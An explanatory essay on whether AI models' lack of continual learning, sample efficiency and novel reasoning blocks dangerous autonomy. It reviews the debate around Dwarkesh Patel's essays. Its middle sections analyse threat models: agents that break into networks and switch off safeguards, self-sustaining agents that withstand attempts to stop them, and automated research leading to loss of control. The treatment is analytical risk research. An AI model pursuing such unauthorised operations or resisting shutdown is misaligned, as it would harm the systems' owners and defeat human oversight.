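# Do gaps in continual learning and novel reasoning block dangerous AI autonomy?

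## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Large language models are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text. Developers also build them into agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out multi-step tasks. AI safety researchers study what such agents might do without permission. Dangerous autonomy here means an AI system's ability to cause serious harm through its own unauthorised actions, without a person steering each step.

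In 2025 some researchers and commentators argued that language models lack basic abilities. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel claimed in a popular June 2025 essay that models cannot learn on the job. Others objected that models need far more data than people do, or that they fail on problems unlike those in their training data. If dangerous autonomy depends on the missing abilities, today's systems are safer than their best test scores suggest.

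### Three premises

The inference from "models lack these abilities" to "models are not yet dangerous" rests on three premises:

1. Dangerous autonomy needs certain abilities: continual learning (gaining lasting knowledge and skill from experience after release, without losing old abilities), sample efficiency (improving a lot from each example or attempt) and novel reasoning (solving problems whose rules or concepts were absent from the training data).
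2. Present systems lack these abilities.
3. Neither scaling (larger models and more training) nor scaffolds (software around a model that gives it tools, saved notes or other agents to work with) will supply them soon.

The first two premises alone don't show that today's systems are safe, because they cover only the bare model, and anyone can put a new scaffold around an existing model. The argument therefore needs the third premise even for today's systems, not just as a forecast. The first premise is also stronger than it looks. Serious harm can come about in several ways, and the conclusion follows only if every one of them needs something the system lacks. Showing that one scenario depends on learning over months rules out only that scenario.

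A critic can reject any one premise and keep the other two. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz comes close to rejecting the first. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, he wrote that being stuck without continual learning "would not stop them from having a transformational impact". He was talking about impact in general, but the point also applies to harm, since breaking into a hospital's network doesn't obviously require remembering the attack a month later.

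In late 2025, the second premise looked solid for continual learning but already doubtful for novel reasoning. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapted tests of human cognition to AI systems and scored ten broad abilities at up to ten points each. On long-term memory storage, which it describes as the capability to continually learn new information, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0, as GPT-4 had two years earlier. On on-the-spot reasoning, which it describes as solving novel problems without relying only on learned schemas, GPT-4 scored 0 and GPT-5 scored 7. The doubt about novel reasoning applies at least to problems as novel as those in a test for an educated adult, though inventing a new branch of science is much harder.

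Most of the public debate has been over the third premise. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be less difficult than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI argued that further scaling would produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that human-level learning would take much more. A system would have to collect its own training data from arbitrary new experiences, work out what problem it is facing, and absorb the result without overwriting old memories. No one had shown a system that could do this. Liu's standard is right for claims about human-level learning, but it is probably too high for claims about danger, because a crude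 substitute may be enough to cause a particular harm.

### Unfit for employment and unfit for harm

Complaints like Patel's support the conclusion that a model is not yet useful as an employee. Inferring from this that the model is not yet dangerous requires a separate argument.

An employer needs the same task done properly every day and loses money on each failure, while someone attempting a break-in may need to succeed only once. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent succeeds on 5% of its attempts, a rate no firm would accept from a bookkeeper. If the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures, fifty attempts give the agent about a 92% chance of getting in at least once ($1 - 0.95^{50}$).

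Unreliability is an obstacle, however, when an operation requires a long chain of steps. A plan with 100 steps, each 95% likely to work and none repeatable, succeeds about 0.6% of the time ($0.95^{100}$). Evidence that models make poor employees is therefore relevant to harms that require months of unbroken competence, but has little bearing on harms that an agent can attempt repeatedly. Unreliability can also become an obstacle to repeatable harms if defenders notice the first failure and make later attempts harder.

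A system might also be an excellent employee and do no harm, because harm requires more than ability. *SysAdmin* (2026), a paper on power-seeking in AI models, makes the usual distinction between capabilities and propensities. For people to lose control, a system needs both strong abilities and a tendency to use them to take control. It also needs an opportunity, such as internet access, permission to run code, or a connection to something important. The argument's three premises concern only ability.

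### How a model learns and when it stops

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers called weights. The weights start out random. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples. The model assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it.

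After weeks or months of this, post-training shapes the model for use. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from people's ratings or from a program that checks the outcome, for example by running code against its tests. Training on tasks that a program can check is often called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Developers then freeze the weights and release the model.

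From that point, nothing a user types changes the weights. But the model also has a context window, the text it can take into account at one time, which includes instructions, documents, the conversation so far and the results of its own actions. A model can get better at a task within a session by drawing on this text, which researchers call in-context learning. Context windows have grown large. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold about two million tokens (short pieces of text), or some 25 novels, according to Transformer. When the session ends, the contents are lost unless something saves them.

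A scaffold can save information by writing notes to a file and putting the relevant ones back into the context window next time. Chat assistants can "remember" a user's preferences this way. The information is stored in the notes, and the model's weights don't change. This works quite well for carrying facts from one day to the next. Skills are harder to carry over, because the scaffold has to find the right note at the right moment, the note has to fit in the context window alongside everything else, and the model has to apply it as written advice each time.

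The alternative is to keep training the model on its new experiences, but this can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when training changes a network's weights to fit something new. Researchers first observed it in very small networks more than 35 years ago, and it still occurs in large ones.

A little calculus explains why. Let $L_{old}(w)$ be the model's error on what it already does well and $L_{new}(w)$ its error on the new material, where $w$ stands for all the weights. One training step on the new material moves the weights by $-\eta\,\nabla L_{new}(w)$. Here the gradient $\nabla$ lists how fast the error grows with each weight, and $\eta$ is a small step size. To a first approximation the old error then changes by

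$$\Delta L_{old} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{old}(w)\cdot\nabla L_{new}(w).$$

If the two gradients broadly agree, the dot product is positive and the old skills improve along with the new one, but if they conflict, the old error rises. The algorithm does not prevent this because $L_{old}$ is not part of the quantity it reduces. If earlier training has already brought the old error to a minimum, small moves in any direction can only raise it or leave it level. A network stores its knowledge across shared weights, so it has no separate set of weights where it could learn the new skill without risk to the old ones.

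Developers have partial remedies. Mixing old examples in with the new ones puts $L_{old}$ back into the sum, but it requires more computation and keeping the old data. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. This works for modest adjustments but, according to Transformer, not for larger changes of skill.

Brains are better at learning new things without erasing old memories, and neuroscientists are still working out how. One common account is that the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in patterns that overlap little, while the neocortex adjusts slowly. A more recent modelling study, described in The Transmitter's *How brains prevent 'catastrophic forgetting'* (2026), suggests that inhibiting particular dendrites, the branches through which neurons receive signals, could also let overlapping groups of neurons form without erasing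 existing memories. Simulations like this show that the problem can be solved in principle, but not how to build a solution into a language model.

The argument tends to leave out one advantage of frozen weights. As the Mint opinion column *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* explains, safety evaluations before release make sense because developers test the same weights that people will use. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for models that keep learning. Continual learning in the weights would therefore both remove a supposed barrier to danger and weaken the tests for it.

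### Three abilities in one month at work

People often group the three missing abilities together as "learning". An imagined new employee's first month in the accounts department of a building firm shows how they differ.

In her first week, a new bookkeeper books an invoice to the wrong project and her manager corrects her. She is sample-efficient if she needs only two such corrections to learn, rather than two hundred. With two hundred she may still become perfectly competent, but training her will have cost the firm a lot of money. Continual learning means that in the fourth week, and the following spring, she still knows how the firm books its invoices and hasn't forgotten double-entry bookkeeping. In the third week, a supplier goes bankrupt halfway through a job, with half the materials delivered and a deposit paid, and the firm has no procedure for it. She needs novel reasoning to work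 out what to do from the contracts and general principles.

A system can have any one of these without the others. A temp who learns things after being told twice, but wakes every morning with no memory of the day before, has good sample efficiency and no continual learning. A language model with a long context window and no saved notes is in roughly the same position when its in-context learning works well. A colleague who learns slowly but never forgets anything has continual learning but poor sample efficiency.

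The three abilities also have different substitutes, which matters for the third premise because finding a substitute for one doesn't show that the other two have one. Saved notes can stand in for memory. Where practice is easy to provide, a developer can make up for poor sample efficiency with more of it, for example by giving a model a great many coding exercises whose results a program can check. Possible substitutes for novel reasoning are long trial and error and broader training data, which leaves fewer problems that are really new to the model.

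### Three routes to harm

The literature on AI risk mostly discusses loss of control, a more drastic outcome than dangerous autonomy. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which a system has departed so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert the unwanted results. An agent can be dangerously autonomous without reaching that state. For example, an agent that spends a weekend inside other people's servers before an engineer shuts it down has done serious harm, even though people regained control.

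The drastic notion is wider in another respect, because *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases in which people passively cede control, even if no system takes an unauthorised action.

Three routes to harm cover most of what writers on the subject fear, and each roughly matches one of the definitions that Hendrycks and colleagues append to their paper.

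The first route is an unauthorised operation lasting hours or days, in which an agent breaks into a computer system, steals data or credentials, or switches off a safeguard. The corresponding definition, "Cyberwarfare AI", refers to more ambitious operations, namely multi-stage campaigns against critical infrastructure. For a short operation, an agent already has much of what it needs in its weights or can find it out during the operation and hold it in its context window.

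On the second route, an agent operates independently for months. It would have to pay for computing power, keep itself running, adapt when its surroundings change and withstand attempts to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues call a system that could do this indefinitely "Self-Sustaining AI". The case for continual learning is most plausible here, because what the agent learns in the first week has to be available in the tenth.

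The third is automated AI research that produces stronger successors. In the same vocabulary, it is called "Recursive AI" when it covers the whole cycle of research and development without human input. The harm is indirect. The system doing the research need not attack anything itself, but its successors might have abilities it lacks, such as continual learning. Whether this research itself requires on-the-job learning and novel reasoning is among the most contested questions in the debate.

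Hendrycks and colleagues say that such systems could arrive before or after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. This is a substantial concession in a paper mainly about measuring the distance to AGI, because it means that a system could be far from general and still capable of something on this list.

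*SysAdmin* adopts a list of five abilities that risk researchers think loss of control would require: agency, deception, situational awareness (an AI's use of information about itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is being tested), autonomous replication and adaptation, and AI research and development. Longer lists add theory of mind, persuasion and the evasion of oversight. None of these lists has separate entries for continual learning, sample efficiency or novel reasoning.

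The omission is only weak evidence against the first premise. "Adaptation" plainly involves some kind of learning, and agency usually includes pursuing long-term goals despite obstacles, which might be impossible without learning. Experts also do not agree on which combination would suffice. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) says it is still unresolved which combination of behavioural properties would mark a system as approaching loss of control, rather than failing one particular test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says the existing evidence concerns component capabilities and does not show that current systems could cause full loss of control.

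### From a profile of abilities to a verdict

In a scalar risk model, an AI system is dangerous if its capability, measured as a single overall level $C$, reaches a threshold $T$ ($C \geq T$). Regulators use a similar model when they treat training compute or the number of a system's weights as a proxy for its capability. Some forecasts of automated AI research also rely on a single measure of progress.

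People who stress missing abilities reasonably object to such models, because a single number cannot show that a system is excellent at one thing and very bad at another. But there is more than one way to account for uneven abilities, and the choice between them determines whether the gaps appear to block dangerous autonomy.

Suppose a hypothetical system is scored from 0 to 1 on four abilities, with 0.95 for coding, 0.8 for planning, 0.2 for on-the-job learning and 0.6 for novel reasoning. The danger threshold in this example is 0.6.

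| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all four scores | 0.64 | Above 0.6: dangerous |
| Weakest score | 0.2 | Below 0.6: not dangerous |
| Route that needs only coding and planning, each at 0.6 | 0.95 and 0.8 | Open |
| Route that needs on-the-job learning above 0.5 | 0.2 | Closed |

The average and the minimum are two ends of one family, as Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, makes explicit. For scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ the generalised mean is

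$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

When $p = 1$, the formula is the ordinary average, in which a strength can fully offset a weakness. As $p$ falls, weak scores count for more. The formula tends to the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean at $p = -1$, and approaches the minimum as $p$ goes to minus infinity. The invented system scores 0.64 on the average, 0.55 on the geometric mean and 0.45 on the harmonic mean, so whether it crosses the 0.6 danger threshold depends on the choice of $p$.

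Real profiles behave in the same way. Fourati applied the family to the scores of Hendrycks and colleagues, using an overall figure of 58% for GPT-5 where their paper has 57%. GPT-5's score drops from 58% at $p = 1$ to 50% at $p = 0.5$, 16% at $p = 0$ and almost zero at $p = -0.5$. The 16% deserves little weight, because $p = 0$ gives the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. The figure is above zero only because Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number.

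Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their average can hide a severe weakness. They liken a mind to an engine "ultimately constrained by its weakest components" and warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for long-term memory would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

That is good advice about generality, but neither paper set out to measure danger, and using the minimum to do so would be a mistake. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues test musical judgment. Lacking it makes a system less general than an educated adult, but doesn't make the system any worse at stealing passwords.

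The third rule, in the last two rows of the table, is based on what each route requires. A route $r$ is open if the system meets the requirement $t_{r,i}$ for every ability $i$ that the route uses. Other abilities don't count. Suppose a scaffold with good notes lifts the invented system's on-the-job learning from 0.2 to 0.55. The average rises to about 0.73 and still gives "dangerous", and the minimum rises to 0.55 and still gives "not dangerous". But under the third rule, the route that was closed is now open, provided that the system meets its other requirements.

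Scalar models still have advantages. Hendrycks and colleagues cite findings that many capabilities of AI systems correlate highly with the computing power used in training, and when abilities rise together, one number summarises them fairly well. People who use a single number also don't need to know what each route requires. This is a serious advantage because the requirements in the table are stipulated, and nobody has measured the real ones.

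A gap is load-bearing if a given route to harm fails without the missing ability, however strong the system is in other respects. A gap is secondary if other strengths can substitute for the missing ability, though the route may then be slower or require more resources. The same gap can be load-bearing on one route and secondary on another.

Hendrycks and colleagues designed their tests to find weaknesses that "compensatory strategies" can hide. For example, they count the use of huge context windows in place of long-term memory as a "contortion" that hides a weakness. That is reasonable for defining general intelligence, but the workaround counts in full when assessing danger, because an AI that breaks into a server can do the same damage whether it relies on long-term memory or its context window.

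They also claim that the workaround is inefficient and expensive, and that it fails to scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If they are right, and if saved notes do no better, the lack of continual learning is at most a secondary obstacle to a short operation, but it blocks months of independence. On the research route, it could be only a temporary block, since a system that got far enough without lasting memory might help build a successor that has it.

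## Dwarkesh Patel's case that models cannot learn on the job

In his June essay, Patel (2025) rejects the claim that today's AI systems would change the economy more than the internet did even if all AI progress stopped. He thinks the largest American companies haven't rebuilt their work around language models because the models are hard to use as workers, not because managers are timid. In his view, the models lack some basic abilities, above all the ability to get better at a job by doing it.

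### The editing tasks and the saxophone

Patel's evidence comes from his own podcast, for which he estimated he had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools with language models. He tried to get the models to rewrite automatic transcripts for readability, pick out clips worth posting, and write essays with him one passage at a time. These are short, self-contained tasks with text as input and output, so they should suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten.

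A new human editor might also start at five out of ten, but Patel complains that the model stays there. His editors noticed for themselves what the audience liked and changed how they worked. With a model, he could only keep rewording the prompt, which never improved the results nearly as much.

Patel explains the problem with an analogy to learning the saxophone. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, hearing the result and adjusting. In the analogy, a teacher instead sends each student away at the first mistake, writes down what went wrong, and gives the notes to a new student who has never touched a saxophone. Patel thinks nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. Each new student corresponds to a frozen model at the start of a session, and the notes correspond to the prompt.

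In-context learning does help for a while. When Patel rewrote bad paragraphs and showed them to the model, its next suggestions were good, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. Some scaffolds, such as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, get round this by compressing a long session into a summary. Patel expects this method to be brittle outside software engineering, because less of what workers know in other fields is in text. Even in software, it often failed him. Claude Code would undo an optimisation he had worked hard on with it, because the summary had left out the reason for the change.

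Further reinforcement learning would change the weights, but a developer would have to build a practice environment for each small part of the job, which nobody had to do for Patel's editors. He concedes that a smarter model might turn a little feedback into practice problems and train itself on them, but he thinks this would be very hard to build and doesn't know how well it would carry over to other kinds of tasks.

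### Two even-odds dates and a sudden jump

Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, said on Patel's podcast that AI would automate white-collar work within five years even if progress stalled, because data on each task is easy enough to collect. Patel estimates that if progress stalled completely, AI would replace less than 25% of white-collar employment. He expects AI would take over many separate tasks, but firms would still need people because models don't build up an understanding of the work as people do.

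Patel would also take an even bet that by 2028 an AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week, including chasing missing receipts and emailing people for invoices. He would take the same bet that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. His test is whether an AI video editor, after six months, would understand the channel and its audience as well as a human editor would. Patel sees no obvious way to build this kind of learning into current models, but he points out that OpenAI had only just released GPT-1 seven years before he wrote.

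Patel's examples of jobs, tax returns and video edits measure usefulness. He doesn't argue that a system unable to learn on the job must be harmless. In his one remark about catastrophe, he calls his probability distributions "super wide" and describes a misaligned superintelligence in 2028 (a system far more capable than people, with goals its developers didn't intend) as "a totally plausible outcome". This is consistent with his 2032 date, since even odds by 2032 leave a good chance that the learning problem is solved much earlier. He gives evidence that models can't learn on the job and a rather tentative forecast that they won't be able to soon, but no reason to think that a system needs this ability to be dangerous.

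Patel also expects capability to rise sharply once models can learn on the job. Copies of a model could merge what they learn, which people can't do, so one model would in effect be learning every job in the economy at once. He thinks that model might quickly become a superintelligence in practice, even if the algorithms didn't improve further. But he expects some warning, because companies compete to release early versions and the first ones will be visibly broken.

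### A difference of kind or of degree

Two long replies appear under the essay. Zvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, identifies their authors as Daniel Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt.

Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and progress accelerates. He agreed with most of the essay but put even odds on human-like learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. He expected AI to surpass human programmers at around the time it could do Patel's taxes. Research would then speed up so much that an advance that feels like it belongs in 2032 would arrive later in 2028. The early versions would be crude. Developers would add a round of training every week and eventually every day, increasingly on data from real work. On this view, automated research can start without continual learning and then produce it.

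Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, shared Patel's rough date of 2032 for dramatic change but rejected his account of what models lack. In Greenblatt's view, people at work mostly learn by noticing that something went well or badly, either from a colleague or by judging the result themselves, and then adjusting. Reinforcement learning has the same structure. He thinks it works worse for current AI because models are weaker at self-verification (judging their own work correctly even while optimising to score well on that judgement) and at sample efficiency. Both are matters of degree, and he says both are improving.

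He gives a rough calculation of how much sample efficiency matters. A human brain performs perhaps $3\times10^{23}$ operations in a lifetime, and AI companies would soon be doing training runs of $10^{27}$. The ratio is

$$\frac{10^{27}}{3\times10^{23}} \approx 3{,}300.$$

If an AI learned as much from each operation as the best human learners do, one training run would contain more than three thousand lifetimes of learning. Greenblatt concludes that such a system would be vastly superhuman almost at once. He expects developers to compensate for lower sample efficiency with far more data and practice for some time, and to fully automate AI research before AI matches human sample efficiency.

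A quantitative deficit can still be large. A learner that needs a thousand times more practice than a person can master chess by playing millions of games, but it can't master something that happens only once. Models can also check their own work more easily on some tasks than on others. An agent trying to log in to a server finds out immediately whether it succeeded, whereas whether a clip is worth posting is a matter of taste. Greenblatt's first weakness therefore probably matters less for breaking into computers than for the work Patel wanted done.

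Greenblatt also doubted that learning was the main limit on most useful work. He wrote that in software engineering, AI agents in mid-2025 couldn't match what people did in three hours, usually because the agents were confused or bad at pursuing a task. If he was right, better planning and reasoning could make agents much more capable even if they learned nothing on the job.

Zvi was blunter and called part of the complaint a "Skill Issue". He argued that if a few rewritten paragraphs teach a model Patel's style, Patel could save a collection of them and load it at the start of every session. Patel could also record the reason for an optimisation in a code comment. In response to the saxophone example, Zvi noted that a user can send the same student back in the same mental state as often as necessary, provide an enormous library of notes, and let the student build tools. He was confident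 that he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly, given enough attempts and the right equipment.

In *Andrej Karpathy*, an October interview with a founding member of OpenAI, Patel later conceded that he might not have tried everything, including fine-tuning. But he added that his friend Andy Matuschak had tried to get good flashcard questions using examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning and retrieval from a database, and had never been satisfied. These are informal reports by demanding users, with no controlled comparison. They give reason to doubt that every case has an easy fix, but they don't show that the fixes fail in general.

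Other readers were divided. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thought models' inability to learn on the job was the kind of limitation that lasts until someone discovers "a magic trick". Herbie Bradley replied that most researchers he knew considered continual learning a big problem to solve before AGI.

### Three sceptics in the autumn of 2025

Patel spent the autumn interviewing well-known researchers who also thought something basic was missing. He began in September with Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of reinforcement learning (*Richard Sutton*). Sutton went much further than Patel, arguing that language models learn what a person would say in a given situation but not what will happen if they act. In his view, they have no goal in the outside world, so ordinary use gives them no signal that an action was right, and a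 surprising result doesn't change them. He also thinks the world is too big for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance.

Patel suggested adding learning from experience on top of a language model. Sutton thought a language model was the wrong place to start, so he saw the deficit as fundamental. He conceded that models trained on mathematics in some sense have a goal, finding the proof, but he attributed this to mathematics being closer to computation than to learning about the physical world. Computer networks fall somewhere between the two, because they run on code but an intruder still has to discover how a particular company has set up its machines.

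Sutton thinks "succession" to AI or to AI-augmented humans is inevitable. He argues that nobody governs humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will tend to gain resources and power. He also sees a danger in the pooling of knowledge that excites Patel, because an AI that absorbs what one of its copies has learned could also absorb hidden goals.

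About a week after the interview, Patel said he still expected language models to reach AGI first. He thought the systems those models then built would almost certainly follow Sutton's vision.

Karpathy listed continual learning among several deficits, with poor computer use and a plain lack of intelligence, and guessed that fixing them all would take about a decade. He compared the weights to a "hazy recollection" of something read a year ago and the context window to working memory. Patel offered some numbers for the difference. Meta trained its Llama 3 model, which has 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens. If each weight takes up 16 bits, the storage available per token of training text is

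$$\frac{70\times10^{9}\times 16}{15\times10^{12}} \approx 0.07 \text{ bits}.$$

For each token in its context window, the same model stores about 320 kilobytes, roughly 35 million times as much. This difference may help explain why models are so much better at using a document in their context window than one they saw in training. Relying on the context window also takes a lot of memory, since a million tokens at that rate would fill 320 gigabytes.

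Karpathy thinks people move some of each day's experience into long-term storage during sleep, and that language models have no equivalent step. But when Patel asked about superintelligence, Karpathy thought the most likely outcome was a "gradual loss of control and understanding", with many autonomous systems competing and some of them going rogue. He didn't suggest that the missing step would protect against this.

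Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in late November that even humans aren't AGIs in the usual sense, because they lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He imagines superintelligence as being like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and goes out to learn a profession. He believes current methods will keep improving for a while "and then peter out". According to *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he expects models that learn like humans and become superhuman in five to twenty years, but doesn't say how.

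He worries about the power of such systems and would like some way to cap it. He also said that today's AI doesn't feel powerful because it makes mistakes, and he predicted that companies would become much more paranoid about safety once it started to feel powerful.

### The December essay

Patel added another argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying a chain of suppliers to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He argues that this would be pointless if a system that learns like a person were close, because the system would pick up Excel by itself, and that AGI is not close unless such a system is.

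Patel illustrates the point with a dinner conversation. A biologist mentioned that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that this was a textbook problem and easy to train a model for. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and a model would need another round of training for the biologist's next task, while she learns as she works.

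The companies' spending is weaker evidence than he suggests. Even if a model could learn well on the job, it might be cheaper for its developer to teach it common skills once than to have every copy learn them for every customer. Patel accepts this objection for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but insists that most jobs depend on skills specific to one firm. His concession matters more for harm than for employment, because browsers and terminals are also basic tools for hackers.

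Patel scorns the idea that automated researchers will solve continual learning. People have worked on the underlying problem for most of a century, and he finds it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn will solve it. An unsigned reply, apparently by an *AI 2027* author, answers that the system only has to speed up ordinary research enough to cut the remaining 5 to 15 years to between one and three, which doesn't require a flash of insight. The reply adds that AI agents could learn as a group. They might need a thousand times more data than a person, but tens of thousands of copies could collect it, and the group could still master a new job faster than people do.

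This wouldn't work for everything. The reply gives the example of winning a war, which a group of agents couldn't learn this way because it can't send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. Among smaller harms, agents can practise breaking into computers on as many test networks as someone builds, but it's much harder for them to practise surviving for months against people trying to shut them down.

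In June, Patel foresaw "a huge discontinuity" in the value of models once they could learn on the job. By December, he expected continual learning to arrive gradually, as in-context learning had since GPT-3, with rival companies quickly copying each advance. He also expected each additional copy of a model to add less. The first thousand AI consultants might each learn a great deal from their work, but the next thousand would learn less, and he doubted that the millionth would learn anything important that the others had missed.

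### Amodei's answer

Dario Amodei disputed the need for continual learning on Patel's podcast in February 2026. He said that users of coding agents rarely complain that the model hasn't worked at the company for a year. Patel replied that software is a special case, because the code serves as an external memory. Amodei answered that if a model can read the code and immediately know what takes a new employee six months to learn, then reading has replaced learning on the job. He described in-context learning as somewhat weaker and shorter-term than human learning, but pointed out that a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read.

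Patel objected that models get worse as their context windows fill up. Amodei blamed this partly on training models with shorter texts than they later have to handle, and called longer contexts an engineering problem. Both men may be right about their own examples, since a codebase is written down but much of what a good video editor knows is not. An attack on a computer system looks more like coding in this respect, because configuration files, error messages and stolen documents are text that an agent can read.

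In the most direct statement about danger in the dispute, Amodei also said that even without continual learning, AI could bring trillions of dollars in revenue and "maybe all of" the security and safety implications he had written about. That is a hedged rejection of the first premise from someone whose company sells the models. He didn't discuss the harms individually, and according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), the conversation contained essentially nothing on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

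### The predictions in October 2026

Only Sholto Douglas, not his colleague Amodei, named 2026 as the year for a solution, though commentators sometimes write as if both had promised one then. Amodei gave no date in his August 2025 remark, as Transformer quotes it, and he gave none until February.

| Who and when | Prediction | Falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas, for 2026 | Continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" | End of 2026 |
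| Patel, December 2025 | Companies release something they call continual learning | End of 2026 |
| Amodei, February 2026 | "Good chance" of a solution within a year or two | Early 2027 to early 2028 |
| Amodei, February 2026 | AI matches a video editor with six months' experience, on a hunch | Early 2027 to early 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, 2025 | Even odds of human-like learning on the job | End of 2028 |
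| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds of the same | 2032 |
| Patel, December 2025 | Human-level continual learning after 5 to 10 more years | Early to mid-2030s |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | Agents that work like employees, in about a decade | About 2035 |
| Sutskever, November 2025 | Models that learn like humans and become superhuman | 2030 to 2045 |

Only the first two predictions are due this year, and Douglas's looks doubtful. By early October 2026, no publicly known system had met Bing Liu's standard for human-level learning, which includes finding its own training data in new experiences and keeping its old knowledge. Amodei's later time frame also suggests that Anthropic had no finished solution in February. But Douglas never defined "satisfying", so a more modest advance by the end of December might count. Patel's prediction for 2026 requires only a product with the right label, so it could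 come true even if the product learns poorly.

Patel's ratings of his own tasks give a small hint that models have improved at the work without learning on the job. In February he gave them seven out of ten for choosing clips, up from the five he had given them for editing tasks in June. The rise presumably came from newer models, because he still couldn't coach them.

Sutton has founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast episode from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, he says language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, a training method he and his colleagues developed. The founders want to build a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human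 brain uses. The episode's summary reports no results, and the founders presumably think no one else has solved continual learning, since they started a company to solve it.

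## Computer use and the cost of learning from little data

Computer use means operating a computer as an office worker does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. In June 2026 Patel wrote that it had improved much more slowly than coding and mathematics, even though it ought to be easy to train. A program can check whether a parcel was ordered or a tax return submitted, much as it can check whether code passes its tests. Extending his complaint of the year before, Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) that models learn so little from each attempt that developers can only train skills a model can practise an enormous number of times.

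### Why a thousand attempts need a thousand copies

Patel's word for the missing property is "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel from the same starting point, in a simulator that behaves the same way every time. Coding is grindable because a developer can take a software project with a feature missing, make a thousand identical copies and set an agent to work in each.

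The training method explains why it takes so many. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning, the model makes a group of attempts at one task and a program gives attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then computes how far each attempt beat the group:

$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

It makes the steps in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the steps in the others less likely. Suppose 30 of 1,000 attempts pass and score 1, and the rest score 0. Each pass then has an advantage of about 5.7 and each failure about −0.18. Steps that are common among the 30 passes and rare among the 970 failures become more likely on balance, so nobody has to identify which step was the clever one.

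If every attempt fails, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing. According to Patel's other essay of that month, *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), this is why developers also buy huge numbers of worked examples from human experts, which give the model some chance of finding a right answer. The model also learns nothing from a group of one attempt, because the mean is then that attempt's own reward.

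Shopping on a real website doesn't fit this scheme, because Amazon will detect and block a thousand agents practising the same checkout. Developers can build replicas of Gmail, Slack and other common applications, but in mid-2026 this still took a lot of human labour. Patel expects computer use to make "a ton of progress" once models code well enough to build the replicas themselves. He also attributes the delay to a shortage of good image and video material in pre-training and to how quickly video fills the context window, but he doesn't try to separate the effects of these causes.

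Patel bases his claim that computer use lags on a general impression of progress, not on scores, and that claim may soon be out of date. His explanation for the lag is plausible and could hold even after the lag ends. If a developer trained a model on cloned websites and it then handled a browser well, that would not count against him, because he predicted that remedy. His explanation would be harder to defend if a model became good at unfamiliar software without practising on anything like it. A higher benchmark score alone would neither confirm nor refute his explanation, because a test that many laboratories can rerun needs a machine that resets between attempts, and so it mostly measures the part of computer use that developers can rehearse.

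### Skills that allow only one run

For many other skills, cloning the applications won't help. Patel's examples are building a business, winning court cases, trading profitably for a day and helping a candidate win an election. The outcome may take months or years, and nobody can rerun a campaign with one speech changed to see whether that speech mattered. Reinforcement learning researchers have long known this as the problem of environments that are reset-free (they can't be returned to the start) and non-stationary (they change in the meantime).

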